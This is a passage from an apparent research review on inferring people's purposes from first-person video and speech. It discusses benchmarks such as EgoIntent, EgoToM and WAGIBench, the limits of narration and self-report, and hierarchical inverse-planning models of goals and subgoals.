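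Suppose someone opening a kitchen drawer wants a spoon with probability 0.50, a corkscrew with probability 0.25 or scissors with probability 0.25. Earlier footage shows the same person putting a bottle of wine on the counter, which we judge four times as likely if they want the corkscrew than if they want the spoon or the scissors. This raises the probability that they want the corkscrew to 0.57. Later footage shows them taking the corkscrew out of the drawer, which confirms that they wanted it.

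A wider view can help as much as a longer one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IntentQA*, give the example of someone pointing at a cup. At a dining table this is a request for water, but beside a sink full of dirty cups it is a request to wash the cup.

Later footage is usually more helpful than earlier footage for identifying an action's purpose, but only some of what it shows is that purpose. For example, cooks often wipe the board after chopping an onion. A learner that treated the next event as the purpose would wrongly conclude that people chop onions in order to wipe the board.

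### Steps that stop before the outcome

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) divides 32 Ego4D recordings into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds each. The recordings cover 15 settings, including kitchens, garages and gardens. Annotators ended each step just before its result became visible and wrote three labels for it.

| Setting | Immediate goal | Role in the procedure | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
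| Kitchen | Grasp the noodle packet | Make instant noodles | Pick up the noodle packet |
| Bedroom | Place folded towel on bed | Organise laundry | Straighten towel |
| Deck | Mark the metal | Record a measurement on the framing | Adjust the tape measure |

The role in the procedure is the label relevant to means and ends, and it is only one level above the immediate goal. The models were instructed not to infer the overall activity from the scene or the objects alone. For the host's chopping, a suitable label might be "prepare vegetables for the soup", which is still far from any purpose involving the friend.

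Three people and the models described the same 320 steps in their own words. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely the meaning of each answer matches the annotators' label. The people also judged whether the visible part of each step was enough to answer from.

| | Immediate goal | Role in the procedure | Next action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean score | 78.3 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
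| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, the best closed model | 59.7 | 56.2 | 45.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model | 48.8 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 43.2 |
| How often people thought they could answer | 91.6% | 84.9% | 70.8% | |

People scored 0 on any question they said they couldn't answer. Dividing each human score by the share of questions people answered gives their average score on those questions, which is between 85 and 87 for all three labels. So when people thought they had seen enough, they were about as accurate about the role of a step as about its immediate goal. The next action was harder mainly because the video often didn't show enough to determine it. In 32.8 per cent of the steps people found several reasonable continuations, and in another 29.1 per cent most of them thought no reliable prediction was possible.

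An answerability of 84.9 per cent is compatible with the claim that short clips leave purposes open, partly because the label is so low in the chain and partly because reviewers checked that the visible part of each step supported the label. If nothing in the drawer clip pointed to a corkscrew, "get the corkscrew" should have failed that check, and the annotators would have had to write something vaguer. The figure therefore covers purposes selected for being visible.

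Movement can also reveal something about purpose. The steps in *EgoIntent* end in mid-action, and an older experiment, *What Will I Do Next?* (2017), used even less. Its data showed only the start of a reach for a bottle, without the surroundings, and a classifier had to predict whether the person would pass the bottle, put it in a box, pour from it or drink from it. Both video and three-dimensional motion capture were useful for this. But the classifier chose from four known purposes, and a learner watching a kitchen has no such list.

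### Shuffled frames and a single frame

Pan and colleagues then tested which parts of the video four of the models used. For 640 steps, they compared up to 16 frames in the correct order with the same frames shuffled, the last frame alone, and just the name of the scene. The table gives the overall scores.

| Model | In order | Shuffled | Last frame only | Scene name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 48.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 | 7.8 |
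| Qwen3.5-Plus | 45.0 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6 | 40.1 | 48.0 | 7.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 39.4 | 37.0 | 42.1 | 4.8 |

The models weren't simply guessing from the type of room. But only Molmo2-8B did reliably better with the frames in order, and it also did better with one frame than with the whole clip. The other three models did reliably better, or no worse, with one frame. Frame order matters for identifying purposes because someone fetching a corkscrew and someone putting it away can produce nearly the same frames in opposite orders.

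However, the advantage of the last frame may not be reliable. In a separate experiment on the same 640 steps, the same models received 16 frames of each step in order and scored between 3 and 7.5 points higher than in the first column. The last frame alone would beat those scores only for Qwen3-VL-32B. Scores from separate experiments aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that small details of the set-up matter a good deal.

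### Fifteen seconds of history

That separate experiment tested history. The models received the step alone, the step with the 5 or 15 seconds before it, or the step with the whole of the previous step. Every version ended at the same moment and contained exactly 16 evenly spaced frames. These are the scores for the role in the procedure, the label that history should help with most:

| Model | Step alone | With 5 s of history | With 15 s of history | With the previous step |
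|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 63.6 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 55.2 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.1 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 51.5 | 49.4 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

History lowered every one of these scores. The obvious suspect is the frame budget. If a step lasts d seconds and the history lasts h seconds, 16 evenly spaced frames leave about

16 × d / (d + h)

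on the step itself. A two-second step has all 16 frames when it is shown alone. With 15 seconds of history, it has 16 × 2/17, or about two. The next table compares this calculation, made for a step in the middle of each range, with the average change in the models' overall scores.

| Length of step | Frames on the step, 5 s of history | Change in score | Frames on the step, 15 s of history | Change in score |
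|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 s | 1.5 | −6.0 | 0.5 | −10.5 |
| 1–2 s | 3.7 | −4.0 | 1.5 | −6.5 |
| 2–4 s | 6.0 | +1.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 4–10 s | 9.3 | −1.8 | 5.1 | −0.7 |

The biggest losses came where history left the fewest frames on the step, as the frame budget predicts. But a shortage of frames can't easily explain the whole loss. Averaged over the four models, the step alone scored 48.2 and the last frame alone, in the other experiment, scored 47.0. The step with 15 seconds of history scored only 43.7. If one frame is nearly enough, then two frames should be too, so the 14 frames of earlier activity probably distracted the models. (For the shortest steps, the evenly spaced frames may also have missed the crucial last moment.)

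These results show that four models didn't benefit from history when it had to share 16 frames with the step, but not that the history contained nothing useful. Pan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the step was already enough to answer from or the history held useful evidence that the models failed to pick out. They propose keeping all the frames of the step, adding a separate set of frames for the history, and choosing steps that are ambiguous on their own. Showing people the history would also help. If people improved and models didn't, the models would be missing useful evidence.

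### Showing what comes next

Pan and colleagues also moved the end of the video. They cut it half a second early, extended it until the outcome was visible, or extended it further into the start of the next step. The scores are averages for the same four models on 508 steps.

| Video ends | Immediate goal | Role in the procedure | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second early | 45.6 | 51.9 | 35.6 |
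| Just before the outcome | 49.8 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| After the outcome | 57.6 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| During the next step | 55.2 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Showing the models the outcome raised their scores on the immediate goal by 7.8 points. Showing them the next step raised their scores on the next action by 13.2 points, but they could now see much of that action on screen. Scores on the role in the procedure rose only about 2 points in either case.

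Even so, later footage did better than earlier footage, 15 seconds of which lowered the score for the role by almost 5 points on average. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of steps, and because the later footage was a short extension that took fewer frames away from the step.

A gain of 2 points also provides little evidence about purposes that become clear only afterwards, because the reviewers' check disfavored such labels. A fair test would use steps like the one with the drawer, where the visible part supports several purposes and the next ten seconds show which one was right. Annotators would write the label after watching those ten seconds, and models and people would try to match it with and without seeing that footage.

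Hiding the later footage makes sense for an assistant in smart glasses, which has to infer a person's goal while the drawer is still opening. Someone who trains a reward on stored recordings can use that footage. For them, the most relevant condition in this benchmark is the one that includes it, which the designers treated as a leak.

### Five seconds or thirty

In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) tested people with different lengths of video. They gave the language model GPT-4-Turbo the annotators' narration of five-minute stretches of Ego4D. For each stretch, the model picked a moment in the second half when the person moved on to something new. Using the narration of what happened next, it wrote down the person's goal, three key actions that followed, and a belief that would explain them. In the example it was given to copy, someone picks up scissors. The goal is to sew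 a piece of cloth, the next actions are to trim the thread and pass it through the needle, and the belief is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the wrong options from the earlier narration alone. The wrong beliefs and actions also had to fit the true goal, so they describe other ways the same task could have continued. Li and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without any context, checked the rest by hand, and kept 351 questions about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about actions.

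Later events therefore determine the correct answer, but whoever answers sees only what came before. The hand check required the earlier video to support the answer, so this benchmark also favours purposes that are visible in advance. Nobody asked the people wearing the cameras what their goals were, and a language model inferred the "true" goal from sentences written by annotators who weren't there.

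Four people answered a subset of 225 questions after watching the last 5 or 30 seconds before the chosen moment. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact human scores and adds results for newer models. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| People, last 5 s | 89 | 71 | 77 |
| People, last 30 s | 88 | 72 | 78 |
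| GPT-4-Turbo, 20 frames | 83 | 45 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24 frames | 86 | 47 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 24 frames | 87 | 36 | 31 |

The extra 25 seconds made practically no difference to people. With four participants and perhaps 75 questions of each type, a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Li and colleagues found that the longer video changed some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. They suggest it distracted people from the final moment, which the questions about beliefs and actions depend on.

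When language models read the narration instead of watching the video, more context generally made them more accurate, although their scores for beliefs and actions didn't always keep rising beyond about 30 seconds. More context had a much weaker effect on models that watched the video. They received the same number of frames however long the stretch was, so they had the frame-budget problem again, with 24 frames spread ten seconds apart over four minutes.

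The text results are better evidence that earlier events contain useful information, because with text a longer context did give the model more to work with. But narration leaves out much of what a camera records. With very little context, models did better with a few frames than with a few lines of narration, which in one case didn't mention that the person was reaching for the scissors. Some of the extra narration may only have supplied details that the last five seconds of video would have shown.

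Earlier footage matters most when it rules out something that the final seconds can't. For example, Li and colleagues describe someone working on a lawnmower who checked the oil tank some time ago, and so probably doesn't believe that the oil is low.

### Why goals came out easier

Goals were easier than beliefs or actions for people and for every model in the table, partly because goals aren't tied to one moment. A viewer can guess from almost any frame of a sewing session that the goal is to sew, but has to watch the last few seconds closely to suspect that the thread is too thick. Questions about goals also offer three quite different activities to choose from, while the four options for a belief all belong to the same activity.

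So a score of 87 per cent on goals means that a model can usually recognise the activity. None of these questions requires it to choose between a means, such as having soup, and the end it serves, such as feeding a friend.

Recognising the right goal in a list is also easier than naming it, as a reward learner would usually have to do. Liu and colleagues asked models to write the goal themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which picked the right goal from a list 86 per cent of the time, wrote one that was both correct and informative only 20 per cent of the time. About three quarters of its answers were true, but most were too vague. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the internal activity of two smaller models to make them attend more to the picture and the question. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the share of goals that were both correct and informative from 9 to 35 per cent. The models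 were given no extra video, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in using what is already on the screen.

These models are not the strongest available. The original *EgoToM* tests, published in March 2025, used models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among those added in 2026. *EgoIntent* covered 15 models, some of them released in 2026, but none came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google's entry was the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. A stronger model might make better use of history, especially with more frames.

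### An hour, a week, four months

Much longer recordings now exist. For EgoLife, six people lived together for a week and wore camera glasses while they prepared for an Earth Day party. EgoLifeQA, a test based on it, has 500 multiple-choice questions about 50 hours of one person's footage. *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes questions about where things are, what happened, what habits people have and how they interact. The questions in *MA-EgoQA* (Kim, 2026) require all six people's recordings. For *EgoMonth* (2026), participants each recorded 20 to 120 days, and some questions are about behaviour that emerges over many days.

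Few of these questions concern what an action was for. *LongEgoRefer* (2026) uses recordings about an hour long, but the task is to find where an object appears. *LifeEval* (2026) observes that most tests of first-person video concern past events and have little connection to the user's goals. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes one exception, which combines video with records of the wearer's history.

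Recordings of this length could still show events that clips miss. Suppose the host invites the friend once a week and the friend cancels one time in ten. A week of recording has a 10 per cent chance of including a cancelled dinner. The chance rises to 27 per cent over 20 days, with about three dinners, and to 83 per cent over 120 days, with about 17. A learner that sees the host put down the knife on an evening when the friend cancels has evidence that the host isn't a hobbyist. Using several cameras also helps. If one person in a shared house chops the onions and another lays the table, a recording of only one of them doesn't connect the two tasks.

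Sixteen frames are too few for a 50-hour recording, since they would be more than three hours apart. Systems therefore condense the recording first. *EgoSelf* (2026), for example, cuts it into 30-second clips, extracts people, objects and events from each, and links them in a graph. This brings back the problem of the short clip. If the note on one clip is only "opened drawer", the system has to connect it with a note about a corkscrew to work out why the drawer was opened, and it can't use any detail that the notes left out.

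### Ends that never reach the camera

Every question in EgoLifeQA comes with a *target time*, the stretch of video that contains the answer. Many ends have no target time because the camera doesn't record them. In EPIC-KITCHENS, a meal eaten in another room would be missing even if the camera ran in the kitchen for many more hours. People also take cameras off when they have company, and are likely to do so for dinner with a friend.

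Sometimes the intended end never happens. If the friend cancels after the soup is ready, the host may freeze it. The complete recording then ends with the soup going into the freezer, and a learner that infers purpose from later events will conclude that the host was stocking up.

In other cases, the end is to prevent something. Someone who salts an icy doorstep wants nobody to slip. If the salt works, even a recording of the whole winter will show only people walking in and out of the house.

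## Adding narration, speech and other records of purpose

The person who salts the doorstep could explain the purpose in one sentence, but a winter of video wouldn't show it. If a recording comes with words, the learner may not have to infer the purpose from the images. But most of the words in existing collections don't mention a purpose, because the people who supplied them didn't know it or were answering a different question.

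### What the narrators were asked

An annotator who writes "opens drawer" adds nothing to what the video already shows. Grauman and colleagues told Ego4D's annotators to describe everything that happened, as if over the phone to a friend who couldn't see the video. Two annotators did this independently for each stretch of video, so one can record what the other omits, but neither knows why the person wanted the drawer open. At best, one of them goes on to write "takes corkscrew", and the reader has to infer that the person opened the drawer to get it.

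The cooks who narrated their own videos for EPIC-KITCHENS knew what their actions were for, but Damen and colleagues asked them for verb-and-object phrases. These phrases average only 2.8 words, which is rarely long enough to include a reason.

Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) also asked participants for reasons in *HD-EPIC*. Nine people recorded everything they did in their kitchens for at least three days, 41 hours in all. They then watched the footage, paused whenever they noticed an action, and said aloud what they had done and, when relevant, how and why. The team found a clause giving a reason in 11,540 of the 59,454 narrations, or about 19 per cent. Participants decided when a reason was relevant, so they may often have left out reasons that seemed obvious.

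Perrett and colleagues print ten narrations to illustrate how they extracted these clauses, and five of them include a reason.

| Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Move a stack of plates to the right hand | To turn off the tap with the left hand |
| Push a bag of potatoes along the fridge shelf | To close the fridge |
| Pick up two pieces of lemon | To weigh them |
| Shake the foil wrapping | To make sure it is empty |
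| Brush onion skin off the board | To avoid eating it by accident |

The first three reasons name only the next step. Only the reason for the onion skin mentions the meal. Five examples may not be typical, but the pattern makes sense because the average action in HD-EPIC lasts two seconds, and people explaining why they did something that small will usually give the most immediate reason that accounts for it.

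In HD-EPIC, participants supplied the recipe for each dish, and the team linked nearly every step to the preparation it required, so fetching a knife counts as preparation for "chop tomato". A learner can follow these links from fetching the knife to the finished dish, but they don't show who ate it.

### Speech that doesn't match the picture

Presenters of instructional videos often explain why a step matters. The HowTo100M dataset, as described in *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022), contains 1.22 million narrated videos of 23,000 tasks. The videos yield 136 million clips averaging about four seconds, each captioned with automatically transcribed speech.

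Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, checked how well the speech in 80 of these videos matched the picture. They found that 15 per cent of the sentences described something visible at that moment, another 15 per cent described something shown earlier or later, and 70 per cent described nothing shown in the video.

Han and colleagues trained two networks to clean up the captions. Each network searches the video for the moment that best fits a sentence, and if the two moments overlap, the sentence's timestamp moves there. Training then ignores sentences that still appear to match nothing in the video.

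This is a sensible way to learn what actions look like, but it can discard purposes. Han and colleagues list remarks about how food tastes and what an action leads to among the sentences that can't be matched to the picture. If a presenter says to cook onions slowly so that they turn sweet, the sweetness is the reason for the step, but it never appears on screen. Greetings and small talk don't appear either, so a designer looking for purposes can't simply keep every sentence. The designer would need a filter that keeps explanations and links each one to the action it explains, which may happen minutes earlier or later.

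*Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) replaces the speech with short descriptions of steps, such as "Remove toast from the oven." These descriptions match what is on screen better than the speech does, but this example leaves out what the toast is for.

When a presenter gives a reason for a step, it is usually a reason for the viewer to follow it, while the presenter may be cooking mainly to make a video.

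### "Because" in video diaries

Video diaries, or *vlogs*, are closer to what a learner needs, because the people in them talk about their own lives. For *WhyAct* (2021), Ignat, Castro and colleagues took videos from five YouTube channels and searched them for passages where a word such as "because" or "since" came within 15 words of an everyday verb. Three paid workers then watched each clip and ticked the reasons it showed or mentioned, using a list that came mostly from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge. The dataset has 1,077 clips, 24 actions and 166 reasons.

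Some of these reasons involve things well outside the clip. The reasons for cleaning include removing dirt and expecting company, and the second is close to the host's reason for making soup. Workers relied on speech alone in 496 clips, on the picture alone in 55 and on both in 423, and did not clearly agree on the rest. Speech therefore helped in about 85 per cent of the clips. It would probably help less often in ordinary recordings, since Ignat and colleagues chose passages containing words like "because".

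The labels are viewers' choices from a list, not the vloggers' own statements, and the workers who chose them agreed only moderately. Some labels give causes rather than purposes. The reasons for falling, for example, include "tripped" and "ladder broke", which answer a different "Why?" from the one that interested Anscombe.

Ignat and colleagues scored several models on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right reasons and penalises wrong ones. Always choosing the most common reason for each action scored 40.6. The best model used only the transcript and scored 43.6, while a version that also used the video scored 41.1. These models date from 2021 and had little training on the task, so their scores are weak evidence about what current models could learn from vlogs.

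### Four kinds of evidence in WAGIBench

Speech is one of several records that might reveal a person's purpose. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of record together in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. Their benchmark, WAGIBench, tests how well a model can infer what someone wearing smart glasses would want a digital assistant to do. The team prepared 165 scripts, and 348 participants acted them out in 3,477 recordings, which contain 29 hours of relevant video.

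Each script has instructions and a *reference goal*, which serves as the correct answer. In one script, the participant puts one object in the recycling bin and has another ready to recycle. The reference goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. Participants chose the objects themselves, so recordings of the same script differ.

| Evidence | What the model receives | Example of a clue |
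|---|---|---|
| Video | Frames from a recording that lasts 30 seconds on average | The person looks at an empty box of an ingredient |
| Audio | An automatic transcript | The person wonders aloud how to file taxes |
| Digital records | The contents of seven phone apps, including a calendar, messages and notes | The calendar has an entry for a trip |
| History | Descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same person, with the request that followed each | The person often meditates in bed |

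Every recording comes with all four kinds of evidence, but the script determines which are relevant. Digital records are relevant to 856 recordings and history to 535. Each is a distraction in the remaining recordings.

To find out how predictable the goals were, the team gave people 584 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When the wrong options resembled the reference goal, people chose correctly 93 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the best model. When the wrong options were quite different, people scored 97 per cent and the best model 91 per cent.

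These questions covered only recordings where the relevant evidence was video and audio, because people struggled to read through the other records. The team also chose recordings whose annotators had agreed almost perfectly about the details, which probably made the questions easier. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since people could hear the soundtrack and the models had only a transcript. In one recording, a person talks about looking for keys, but the transcript is blank.

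Models did much worse when they had to write the goal themselves than when they chose it from a list. Across the full set of recordings, GPT-4.1 chose the right option 88 per cent of the time but scored only 55 per cent when it had to suggest a goal. The second figure is an average that gives half credit for borderline suggestions, so a model whose suggestions were all borderline would score 50 per cent. Veerabadran and colleagues nonetheless describe it as producing relevant goals 55 per cent of the time.

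Another language model graded the suggestions, using the reference goal and the clues from the script. When it compared pairs of suggestions, it agreed with human raters 76.8 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did (75.2 per cent). Larger models scored higher within each family. All the models tested predate 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

### What the extra records added

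The team measured the value of each kind of evidence by adding it to the video in recordings where the script made it relevant. Scores rose by up to 35 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and 30 per cent on the written goals. Audio helped more than digital records or history.

Some of the examples suggest that audio helped so much because participants had nearly spoken their requests aloud. In one, a participant works through a to-do list. A model suggested playing relaxing music when it had only the video. When it also had the transcript, in which the participant asks how to file taxes, it correctly suggested a search on that subject.

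Digital records and history contain much more irrelevant material. When the team removed it, scores for written goals rose by as much as 12 per cent with the digital records and at most 5.6 per cent with the history. Large models gained less because they were already better at ignoring irrelevant material. They also coped well when given all four kinds of evidence at once, while small and medium-sized models were more easily distracted.

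Removing irrelevant records from the phone still left visual distractions in the recordings. In one recording, the relevant calendar entry is a deadline for a university application, but a Christmas tree is visible in the background. Even without the irrelevant records, the model suggested looking up ways to decorate the tree.

These results are more encouraging than those for history in *EgoIntent*, perhaps because WAGIBench supplies the digital records and history as text, so the number of frames stays the same.

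A calendar entry reading "dinner with friend, 7 pm" would reveal the host's purpose, which the chopping can't. A message cancelling the dinner would even help to tell the host from the hobbyist. But a language model invented the records in WAGIBench and worked the script's clue into the appropriate app. The gains therefore come from entries that someone had planned in advance, and many real hosts don't put dinner with a friend in a calendar.

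### Where the goal labels come from

The WAGIBench researchers know each reference goal because they wrote it into a script, but the participants are acting. Someone recording the recycling script may have no interest in what can be recycled. The human score of 93 per cent partly measures how clearly the scripts and actors conveyed the goal, whereas people at home have no reason to make their goals clear to a camera.

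A script can also have more than one sensible goal. In one recording, a participant draws a vase. The reference goal is to search for images of vases and flowers, but everyone who answered this question chose drawing tutorials, and the benchmark scored that answer as wrong.

These goals also differ from ends. Every reference goal is a request that an assistant could carry out, and about two thirds are searches. Someone searches for how to train a dog to sit because they want a dog that sits, and they may want that so that it won't jump on guests. A model could score 100 per cent on WAGIBench and still have identified only means. That is fine for an assistant, but using the same goals as rewards would give a system credit for means.

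Labels from annotators have the opposite weakness to scripts, because the activity may be real but the goal is a guess. Agreement between annotators makes the guess more reliable only if they have evidence about the goal. Otherwise, they may agree because they all assume, for example, that people chop onions to make dinner.

Language models can write labels much more cheaply, and several benchmarks use them. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, *PARSE-Ego4D* took its goals from a language model that read Ego4D's narrations. *EgoToM* did much the same. If the narration reads "opens drawer, takes corkscrew", the model can reasonably write that the person opened the drawer to get the corkscrew. But its only evidence about that person is the annotator's sentences, and it fills in the rest from what people usually do. It would probably give the host and the hobbyist the same goal. A second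 model trained on similar text might then score well by making the same assumptions.

### Asking the person

None of these labels comes from people explaining their own plans. When asked directly, the host can mention a friend who never appears on camera, and a learner could ask a follow-up question when an answer such as "for the soup" gives only an intermediate goal.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the best-known reason to doubt the answers. In one of its studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by settling on a plausible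 cause.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that this conclusion was too sweeping, and that it is more useful to ask when people can report on their thinking than whether they can. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people are most reliable when they report what they are paying attention to at the time, and less reliable when they have to reconstruct something they never noticed or have forgotten.

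This dispute is less of a problem for questions about means and ends than it first appears. The shoppers were wrong about what had influenced their choice, but someone who opens a drawer to get a corkscrew usually has the corkscrew in mind. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own plans than observers do. Answers about more distant goals are less reliable. A host who claims to cook only for friends may also enjoy being admired for it, perhaps without realizing it.

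It also matters when participants give their reasons. HD-EPIC's participants gave theirs while watching the footage after recording. This kept the narration from disturbing the cooking, but it also let them see what they did next. Someone who has forgotten why they moved the potatoes can watch the fridge close and infer a reason from that. Asking during the activity would reduce this problem but interrupt the activity.

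A learner can treat an answer as evidence without assuming that it is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cook is equally likely to be expecting a friend or making soup for the week. A cook who is expecting a friend says so with probability 0.5, and one who isn't claims to be with probability 0.02. Hearing about a friend raises the probability that one is coming from 0.5 to 0.96, while hearing nothing lowers it to 0.34. In EPIC-KITCHENS, a cook would hardly ever mention a friend, so silence would leave the probability close to 0.5.

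Even a truthful answer may not reveal the person's end. A hobbyist who happens to have invited a friend could also say that a friend is coming. To tell the hobbyist from the host, the learner would have to ask whether the person would still cook if the friend cancelled. People would then have to predict their own behaviour, which may be harder than describing a plan they already have.

Asking about every action also takes a lot of time. HD-EPIC's participants each spent about 50 hours on the project and produced an average of 4.6 hours of video, or about 11 hours of work for each hour of footage, although that includes making the recordings and logging the ingredients. Asking "What was all this for?" once per recording would have taken far less time, because there were 156 recordings and each participant would have answered about 17 times.

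## Fitting a model of goals and subgoals

A cook who says "I'm getting the ladle" explains why a drawer is open, but a learner that only attaches rewards to states cannot represent that explanation. A *hierarchical goal model* represents an activity as goals, steps that serve the goals and substeps that serve the steps. It can record that the cook opened the drawer to make the soup, and then reward only the soup. Some researchers build such a model by writing down how a person with a given goal would plan, then inferring the goal from the person's actions. Others train networks on long videos that annotators have described at more than one level.

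### A plan with a stop on the way

*Inverse planning* infers a goal by asking which goals would have made the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied it to a dot moving through a maze. Every move has a small cost until the dot reaches its goal, so a sensible dot takes the shortest route. If the goal is g, the probability of making move a from square s is

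π_g(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_g(s, a))

where Q_g(s, a) is minus the expected cost of getting to g after that move, and β sets how reliably the dot picks the best move. This is Boltzmann rationality again, and as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the likelihood of a path is the product of these probabilities.

Now suppose the dot heads for a stop v, reaches it after k moves, and only then heads for g. A simple version of the likelihood uses v for the first part of the path and g for the rest:

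P(path | v, g) = π_v(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_v(a_k | s_k) × π_g(a_k₊₁ | s_k₊₁) × … × π_g(a_T | s_T)

If v is the open drawer and the recording ends as the drawer opens, the path contains only the π_v factors, which are the same for every final goal.

With enough stops, a model can explain any path. Baker and colleagues guard against this by giving a stop a prior probability, κ, so that extra stops need support from the path. Suppose, with invented figures, that κ is 0.5, the stop could be any of 100 squares, and a detour is 20 times as likely if the dot meant to visit a particular square as if it was heading straight for its goal. The odds of that stop against no stop begin at 1:100. One detour raises them to 1:5, a second to 4:1 and a third to 80:1. A single detour is therefore probably a slip, but three through the same square almost certainly aren't. This inference requires all three detours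 to come from the same dot, and a collection of clips from different kitchens doesn't include repeated trips by one person.

### What people made of the dots

Baker and colleagues compared four models with the judgments of people who watched the dots. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens moving towards goals. In the first experiment, 16 people watched an alien set off in a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the film paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and then rated the goals the alien might have had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien and judged whether it would take a direct route from a new starting place or one that went through a possible stop.

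The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
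| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the model in the last row did almost as well as the best one because most aliens walked fairly directly to a goal. The difference came from moments when the latest move fitted goals A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier walked round a wall instead of through a gap in it. The gap was the quicker way to B, so people took the alien's not using it as evidence against B and rated A nearly twice as likely.

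The fixed-goal model and the model with a stop both give one final goal for a whole path, so in the second experiment they had to give the same answer at every point. People's answers varied along the path, and the instructions may have encouraged this by mentioning that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

Only the results of the third experiment require a model with a stop. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each earlier stop as a change of mind and predicted further random changes. The model with a stop was the only one to predict, as people did, that the alien would visit the same square again.

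These correlations measure agreement with viewers, not accuracy, because the aliens had no real goals to identify. A model that reaches 0.96 reproduces how people interpret movement, including any mistakes they make.

### Stops that aren't means

In the third experiment, people didn't infer a stop when the alien passed above a wall that stood between it and its goal, but they did when the alien went out of its way to the same place for no visible reason. The model correctly made the same distinction, but this means that the model's subgoals are mostly not means to the final goal.

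Getting above the wall is a means to reaching the goal, and the shortest plan already goes that way, so the model doesn't have to include a separate stop there. Adding a stop improves the explanation only if going there makes little sense as a way of reaching the goal. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps making the same detour on the way home from work, perhaps to buy groceries. The detour doesn't help the person get home, but it may help them make dinner, a goal the model leaves out, or they may just like the shop.

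The model also treats the subgoal as compulsory. If a learner stored "open the drawer" as a subgoal of making soup, it would predict that the cook will open the drawer even when the ladle is already on the counter. A learner that represents the goal and the effects of each action can work out a new plan that skips the drawer. It therefore seems safer to have a planner derive the means from the goal than to store them as a list of required steps.

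Real activities have many parts, and nobody tells the learner how many. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) address this problem in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*. It matters both for learning a skill from demonstrations and for helping somebody finish a task. Their model is *nonparametric*, so it doesn't fix the number of subgoals in advance. Methods of this kind divide a demonstration into stretches that each make sense as a direct approach to one subgoal, and they add a subgoal only when it improves the explanation enough.

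Such a method can discover that cooks open the drawer, take the ladle and then stir the soup. On its own, this order doesn't show why they opened the drawer. A cook who turns on the radio before every meal produces the same kind of sequence, even though making soup doesn't require a radio. To distinguish a necessary step from a habit, the method also needs a model of the world that includes the facts that stirring requires the ladle and that the ladle was in the drawer. Finding the subgoals doesn't provide these facts.

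### One drawer, two parents

Suppose a clip shows someone opening a cutlery drawer, who is either making soup or tidying the kitchen. We start with probabilities of 0.6 for soup and 0.4 for tidying. People open the drawer about equally often in both activities, so the clip leaves these probabilities unchanged, as with the chopped onion.

The two goals differ in what should happen next. Baker and colleagues predict future actions by working out the prediction under each goal and weighting it by the probability of that goal:

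P(next step | clip) = Σ P(next step | goal) × P(goal | clip)

The probabilities under each goal are invented.

| Next step | If making soup | If tidying | Without knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes out the ladle | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Puts clean cutlery in | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Something else | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

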